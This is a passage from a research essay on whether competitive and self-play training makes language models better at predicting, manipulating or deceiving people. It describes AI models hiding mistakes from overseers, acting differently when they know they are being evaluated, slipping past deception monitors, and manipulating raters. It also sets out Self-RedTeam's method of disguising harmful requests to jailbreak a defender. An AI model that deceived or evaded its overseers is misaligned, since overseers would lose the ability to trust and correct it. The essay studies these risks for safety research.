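Other experiments have found that reinforcement learning can produce abilities the starting model effectively lacked. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model from scratch on an invented grammar, so they knew exactly what it had seen. It learned to simplify strings of letters one step at a time, but the harder problems needed more steps than the length limit allowed. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several steps into one. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) also found that rewarding correct answers improved mathematics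 scores more than just strengthening a model's existing preferences did.

Both sides may be right about different tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could already solve. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, adds that a model with every component skill can still learn nothing if it never combines them into a successful attempt. In Qu's experiments, a modest amount of training on examples that combined the skills was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

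Pretraining covers ordinary conversation thoroughly, so competitive training seems more likely to strengthen a model's existing ability to predict ordinary users than to create a new one. It might add more in situations that web text rarely describes, such as a tired reviewer checking code written by an AI agent.

Repeated attempts can't settle this for human raters, because when a rater chooses between two answers, a model that guesses at random will be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. A better test is to give the original model some help, such as worked examples or brief training on other people's choices, and see whether it catches up with the model that played games.

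### Training theory of mind directly

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5-7B without games, by rewarding correct answers to three sets of questions about people's beliefs. One set, FANToM, uses conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss part of what the others say. Training raised accuracy on FANToM's false-belief questions from 27% to 91.5%. The researchers then asked the model to list everyone in such a conversation who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question. It scored 41%, compared with 43% before training.

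Sarangi and Salam also trained versions of the model on every combination of the three sets and tested them on OpenToM, a set of stories that none had trained on. These versions scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the original model. *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (Sarangi and Salam, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports that gains on unfamiliar tests sometimes appeared during training, but they were unpredictable and did not extend to other tests.

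Their results on Hi-ToM, another of the training sets, were stranger. Its questions concern chains of beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the keys are. After training on chains of up to three people, the model scored 73% on questions about one person's belief and 94% on chains of four, which it had never seen. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely explanation. On the longer chains, a model can get 99% of the answers right just by giving the object's location when the first person named in the question left the scene.

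Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight test collections they examined, including all three that Sarangi and Salam trained on. Shortcuts can also distort comparisons between training methods. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that imitation beat reinforcement learning, but they trained on collections with shortcuts.

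Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcut. They trained one version to imitate correct answers, and had another write out its reasoning and rewarded it for correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| OpenToM, edited to reverse the answer | 46.0% | 66.0% | 81.2% |
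| ToMATO, not used in training | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM, not used in training | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

The edited stories changed a crucial detail, such as "like" to "dislike". The model trained with reinforcement learning held up much better on these stories than the one trained by imitation, so it probably hadn't just learned surface patterns. But it gained 43 points on OpenToM and only 3 on ToMATO. Its larger gain on ExploreToM is harder to interpret because models can use shortcuts on that dataset. The main comparisons also lack a control trained equally long on problems that don't involve people.

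The researchers also gave the original model the trained model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and its accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46% to 75%. The original model could evidently use most of this reasoning but didn't produce it by itself. This is consistent with training having made a skill from pretraining easier to use, although the reasoning may sometimes have revealed the answer.

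If training directly on beliefs transfers only modestly to new questions, competitive training probably transfers less because its reward is less informative, though a wide range of opponents could make up for this.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Competitive training could build a new skill, make a skill from pretraining easier to use, or teach habits that suit the training opponent. The table shows what researchers should find in each case.

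| Effect of competition | Predictions of new people | Original model, with help | Probes before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New skill | Better, even for people with unusual views | Stays behind | More information about people afterwards |
| Easier use of an inherited skill | Better with an ordinary prompt | Catches up | About the same information |
| Habits suited to the opponent | Better only for people who resemble the opponent | Does as well or better with most people | Little change |

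Competition may well do more than one of these. The Werewolves model's skill at hiding looks like a habit, since it helped only against Gemma. Its skill at finding hidden players, however, carried over to a new opponent. Cicero doesn't fit any of the rows well, because much of its knowledge of people came from human games. None of the experiments so far shows that competition built a new skill at predicting people.

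### An experiment that could separate them

The experiment would start with one model that can already follow instructions and has imitated some games. Otherwise, a copy might improve just by learning to follow rules, as probably happened in part of the *SPIRAL* experiments. Researchers would then give four copies the same amount of reinforcement learning:

- The control copy solves problems that have no opponent.
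- The fixed-opponent copy always plays the same frozen model.
- The self-play copy plays itself.
- The diverse-pool copy plays many models with different habits, without being told which one it is facing.

The copies also need similar patterns of reward. A copy in self-play wins about half its games however much it improves, while a control copy trained on mathematics problems may soon solve nearly all of them. Researchers could keep the control copy's success rate close to the others' by giving it harder problems as it improves. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, shows that the details of how a model is rewarded can matter. Two copies of a small model received identical rewards, but the rewards depended on only one copy's answers, and that copy later learned a new task faster.

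A fifth copy, trained on cooperative games, would also be useful. If it improved as much as the competitive copies, the cause would be practice with other players rather than competition.

The tests should use people who contributed nothing to the training. Each copy would see several of a rater's past choices between pairs of answers and forecast the next one. It would also read the first half of a user's conversation and forecast, say, whether the user will accept a wrong answer or question it. The copies would only make forecasts, so they couldn't score higher by writing more fluently. Wang and Liu (2025) use this approach in *Observer, Not Player*, in a demonstration where a model watches rock, paper, scissors and gives probabilities instead of playing. They score the probabilities, which shows whether the model is overconfident as well as whether it is right.

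The researchers would also probe each copy before and after training for facts about the person, such as whether a user has read the document under discussion. If they find more of these facts after training, they could suppress that information and check whether the forecasts get worse.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the original model correctly predicts 60% of raters' choices. After training, the control copy gets 62% right and the diverse-pool copy 66%. The control copy gained 2 points by training without an opponent, so competition accounts for the other 4 points of the diverse-pool copy's 6-point gain. Someone who looked only at the diverse-pool copy would credit the games with all 6.

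To find out whether those 4 points reflect a new skill, the researchers could give all three models the same brief training on other people's choices. Two possible results are:

| Model | Before the brief training | After it, if the skill was inherited | After it, if the skill is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 68% | 64% |
| No opponent | 62% | 68% | 65% |
| Diverse pool | 66% | 68% | 70% |

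If all three models reach 68%, competition only made a skill from pretraining easier to use. A remaining gap of 5 points would suggest a new skill, though the brief training might not have brought out everything the other models could do. The 4 points could also come from a habit, such as always expecting the more confident answer to win. In that case, the diverse-pool copy would do better than the control copy with most raters but worse with those who distrust confidence.

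A difference of 4 points is also hard to detect. Each copy would have to make about 1,150 independent forecasts for the difference to be twice its standard error. In practice it would need more, because one rater's choices tend to resemble each other. Repeated runs of the same training can also differ by several points, as He and colleagues' Werewolves runs did on unfamiliar games, so researchers would need to train several copies of each kind.

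## How much risk competitive training adds

If a developer found that games had made a model better at predicting people, they would still need to know how much this matters in the finished assistant. Nearly every assistant is also trained on human feedback, which can teach a model to win approval for wrong answers even without an opponent. The useful comparison is therefore between a model trained with both human feedback and competition and the same model trained with human feedback alone.

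### The marginal comparison

Let *X* be how often a model gives a wrong but persuasive answer when it could have given a correct one. The risk that competition adds is

*X*(feedback and competition) − *X*(feedback alone).

Competitive training would also affect a model trained without human feedback. If the effect is the same size with and without feedback, the risks from competition and feedback add up. If it is smaller with feedback, the two partly substitute for each other, perhaps because both teach a model to sound confident. If it is larger with feedback, they reinforce each other.

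In the earlier RLHF example, evaluators approve of a wrong, persuasive answer more often than a correct, plain one. This example can produce any of these results. Suppose competitive training comes before RLHF and makes the persuasive answer more common. The table shows how often the model gives that answer with and without competitive training.

| Before RLHF | After RLHF | Added by competition before RLHF | Added by competition after RLHF |
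|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 2% | 7% → 13% | 1 point | 6 points |
| 20% → 40% | 65% → 83% | 20 points | 18 points |
| 60% → 80% | 92% → 97% | 20 points | 5 points |

With the approval rates and penalty from that example, RLHF multiplies the odds of the persuasive answer by about 7.4 in every row. In the top row the tactic is rare and its use can still increase a lot, so competition and feedback reinforce each other. Competition can't add much in the bottom row, where the model already uses the tactic most of the time. Competition should therefore add the most risk when it introduces tactics that work on people and that the model would otherwise rarely try. The formula doesn't predict how many such tactics a model would pick up from games.

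### The case that competition adds little

RLHF trains a model on the people it might exploit, rewarding what works on raters over tens of thousands of comparisons. Pretraining has already given the model a great deal of knowledge about people. A game rewards whatever works on the other players, and some of that is useless with anyone else, such as the Werewolves model's tricks for hiding from Gemma. If RLHF comes after the games, it will also discourage any habits from them that raters dislike. Competitive training would then add little to what the rest of training teaches more directly.

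The model trained on feedback alone has also been through a kind of competition. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) point out that developers, consumers and regulators influence which models people keep using and copying and which they abandon. If a company keeps the version that users preferred over the alternatives, that version has won a contest for human approval, even if it has never played a game.

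Feedback on single answers may not change tactics that span several messages. A model might learn from competitive games to find out early in a conversation what someone knows, then use this several messages later. Raters who compare single answers would rarely see the whole tactic, so their ratings would neither strengthen nor remove it.

Competitive training will add less risk as developers train on feedback that covers longer interactions, such as whole conversations. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy model on feedback alone, and it learned to treat susceptible users differently from others, though its users were simulated.

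### The case that competition adds a lot

A single rating contains very little information about what another person believes, but a game can supply much more. An opponent who adapts will eventually exploit any fixed habit, hidden information makes the result depend on what each player believes, and a long game gives players time to test and correct their guesses about each other. An agent that works with the same people for days is in a similar position, so skills learned in such games might help it.

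Hammond and colleagues argue that when agents repeatedly exploit each other's weaknesses, each has to fix its own and find new ones in the other, so every improvement creates a harder challenge. They cite a game of hide-and-seek in which this process led agents to use tools and coordinate in sophisticated ways. In another experiment, an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. Hammond and colleagues warn that this process could continue indefinitely and be impossible to predict.

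They also think competition could change what agents tend to do. Evolution may have favored deception, aggression and spite in people because these traits sometimes helped in conflicts. Training could favor them in AI systems for the same reason, especially if it rewards an agent for doing better than others rather than for doing well. Training on human feedback can encourage flattery, but it doesn't reward a model for making the evaluator lose.

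But most training of language models against opponents lacks some of these ingredients. The opponent is often a frozen model or a copy of the learner. In hide-and-seek with two hiding places, a model could win more often without forming accurate beliefs about the other player. Hammond and colleagues' examples of manipulation also involve agents exploiting other agents, not people.

Cooperative training can also involve hidden information and partners who adapt. Hanabi is a cooperative game with hidden information, and a customer trying to fix a broken printer adapts to what an assistant says. If models learn to track beliefs through long interactions with people who know different things, cooperative training could teach this just as well. Some of the risk that people attribute to competition may therefore come from any training that involves other agents.

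The starting model matters too. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which populations of language models played a game that tempted them to be selfish, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. The Claude population cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. The GPT-4 population started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini's rate was often below 60%. The experiment didn't change any model's weights, but it suggests that the same competitive pressure can affect assistants quite differently.

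### When a rival makes a model safer

Competition can also reduce risk. A debate opponent can expose errors that a judge would miss. This is how a critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment kept the solver from fooling its judge for so long. Developers can also use an opponent to train a model to resist manipulation.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a single model play both attacker and defender in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, using a method called Self-RedTeam.

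1. The attacker receives a harmful or a harmless request and rewrites it. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent, or a harmless one look suspicious.
2. The defender reads the new version and answers or refuses. Each player reasons privately first, and the other can't see this reasoning.
3. A separate classifier decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
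4. The attacker wins points if the defender helps with something harmful or refuses something harmless. The defender loses the same number.

Harmless requests are necessary because a defender that faced only harmful ones could win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a small reward for preserving the original intent, and both players earn one for following the required format.

Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches an equilibrium, the defender answers every possible request safely. If one request still produced a harmful answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything, so the game would not be at an equilibrium. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safely" means only that the reward model scores the answer as safe.

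The researchers also trained a defender on a fixed set of requests with no live attacker. This is close to the marginal comparison, although they measured resistance to harmful requests rather than exploitation of people. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, which had already been through RLHF. In two runs, they mixed in ordinary conversations written by the original model. The last column is the model's win rate against GPT-4o on a test of general requests.

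| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Win rate on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed requests | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Live attacker | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed requests and ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Live attacker and ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

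Training against a live attacker made the model considerably harder to fool on this test. On a collection of prompts that tell a model to ignore its rules, however, the two versions trained with ordinary conversations performed about the same. Attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time after training on fixed requests and 10.6% after training against a live attacker. The live attacker's advantage may also come from the variety of its attacks, in which case a large enough fixed collection might have worked as well.

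The opponent doesn't seem to have caused the drop in general ability, since the model lost about as much without one. Another self-play run, in which the model didn't write out private reasoning, kept its win rate at 37.7% even without ordinary conversations in its training. On Llama-3.1-8B, though, the defender trained without the reasoning answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. The full method raised this to 93.6%, but Llama's win rate on general requests still fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

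These gains probably don't come only from overfitting to the training classifier, because they also appeared with other judges. But a model that resists manipulation by users could still manipulate its overseers. For example, it could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still hide a mistake from the person reviewing its code.

Self-RedTeam also makes the model practice disguising its intentions, and the same model later answers users. The attacker became more inventive than one trained against a fixed defender, and the original model was much worse at predicting the words in its attacks. Liu and colleagues' safety tests measure how the model responds to requests, so they can't show whether it would disguise its own mistakes. Developers could reduce this concern by training the attacker as a separate model and releasing only the defender, though they would then have to train two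 models.

Training against a rival that looks for deception may make the deception that escapes detection less effective. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of spoofing, in which a trader misleads a market about supply or demand. As detectors improved, spoofing strategies could adapt to avoid them but became less effective at misleading the market. Hammond and colleagues compare this to a spammer who misspells words to get past a filter, which makes the message less convincing. A model's misleading answers could likewise become less effective as a monitor learns to catch them. In prover-verifier games, however, training against a better checker produced wrong solutions that people found harder to catch.

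### If limited ability keeps the risk low

How much an added skill matters depends on what currently prevents harm. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

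METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

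A simple calculation shows why the reason for low risk matters. Suppose a model causes serious harm only if it tries to, its human overseers don't notice, and it gets past every other safeguard.

| Main reason for low risk | Tries | Escapes notice | Gets past other safeguards | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good alignment | 0.1% | 20% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Limited ability | 10% | 0.2% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |

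Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-aligned model and a less aligned model start out equally safe. If competitive training adds one percentage point to each model's chance of escaping notice, the well-aligned model's risk rises by 5%, while the less aligned model's risk rises to six times its starting level. Perfect skill at escaping notice would raise the well-aligned model's risk to five times its starting level and the less aligned model's to 500 times.

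If METR is right, current models are more like the second one, and a modest gain in predicting overseers could matter a lot. But predicting people may not be the ability that limits the harm they can do. Even a model that anticipates its reviewers perfectly can't do much harm if it can't carry out a long plan without making mistakes. In that case, training on software and mathematics might add more risk than training on Werewolves.

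If a model could predict its overseers better, the evidence that it poses little risk would also be less reliable. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worried that evaluation awareness could weaken the results of alignment tests. A model that knew what its testers were looking for could show them the behavior they hoped to see, leading them to underestimate both its ability and its willingness to cause harm.

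### Features of training that should change the answer

Whether a model learns tactics it wouldn't otherwise have tried probably depends most on the variety of its opponents. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When attacker and defender learned together, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A wider range of tactics is more likely to include something that works on people, and RLHF could then make even a rare tactic common. One opponent that keeps changing may therefore carry some of the same risk as a large pool of fixed ones.

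The more the opponents in competitive training resemble people, the more of the tactics learned against them will work on an evaluator. Developers have good reasons to make simulated users less forgiving and more realistic, since an assistant trained on realistic users should be more helpful. But this would also make competitive training against those users riskier.

Games that involve communication should add more risk than purely tactical ones, because most oversight of language models involves reading what they write. A model that plays Werewolves practices choosing what to tell people and what to leave out, whereas one that learns when to bluff with a weak hand in simplified poker has learned about bets. Purely tactical games could still improve a model's planning.

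The length of the games matters too. Each Self-RedTeam game lasted a single exchange. On Qwen2.5-14B, training cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses a single message, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which attacks over several messages, fell only from 76% to 66%. X-Teaming also uses GPT-4o to plan its attacks, so length isn't the only difference, but practice in short exchanges seems to carry over less well to long ones. If the same is true of exploiting people, short games should add little risk in long conversations.

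The added risk also depends on whether training on human approval comes after the games. If it does, it would probably remove the lies that raters catch but leave the omissions they miss, so an assistant could become both more polite and harder to oversee. If the games come last, no later training filters out what the assistant learned from them. Hammond and colleagues consider it largely unknown whether the effects of multi-agent training persist after fine-tuning.

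In Self-RedTeam, mixing in ordinary conversations restored the model's general ability but undid part of what it had learned from the live attacker. The success rate of disguised requests rose from 27.2% to 37.2%, still well below the 50.5% for the version trained with ordinary conversations but no live attacker. Ordinary training reduced the effect of competition but did not eliminate it, which is limited evidence that a harmful effect might be just as persistent.
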